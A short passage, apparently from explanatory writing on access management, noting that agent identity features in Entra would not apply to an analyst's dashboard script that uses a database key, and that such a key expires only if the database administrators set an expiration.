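These features would be of little use for the analyst's dashboard because it is a script with a database key, not an agent with an identity in Entra. The key would expire only if the administrators of the sales database had set an expiration date.
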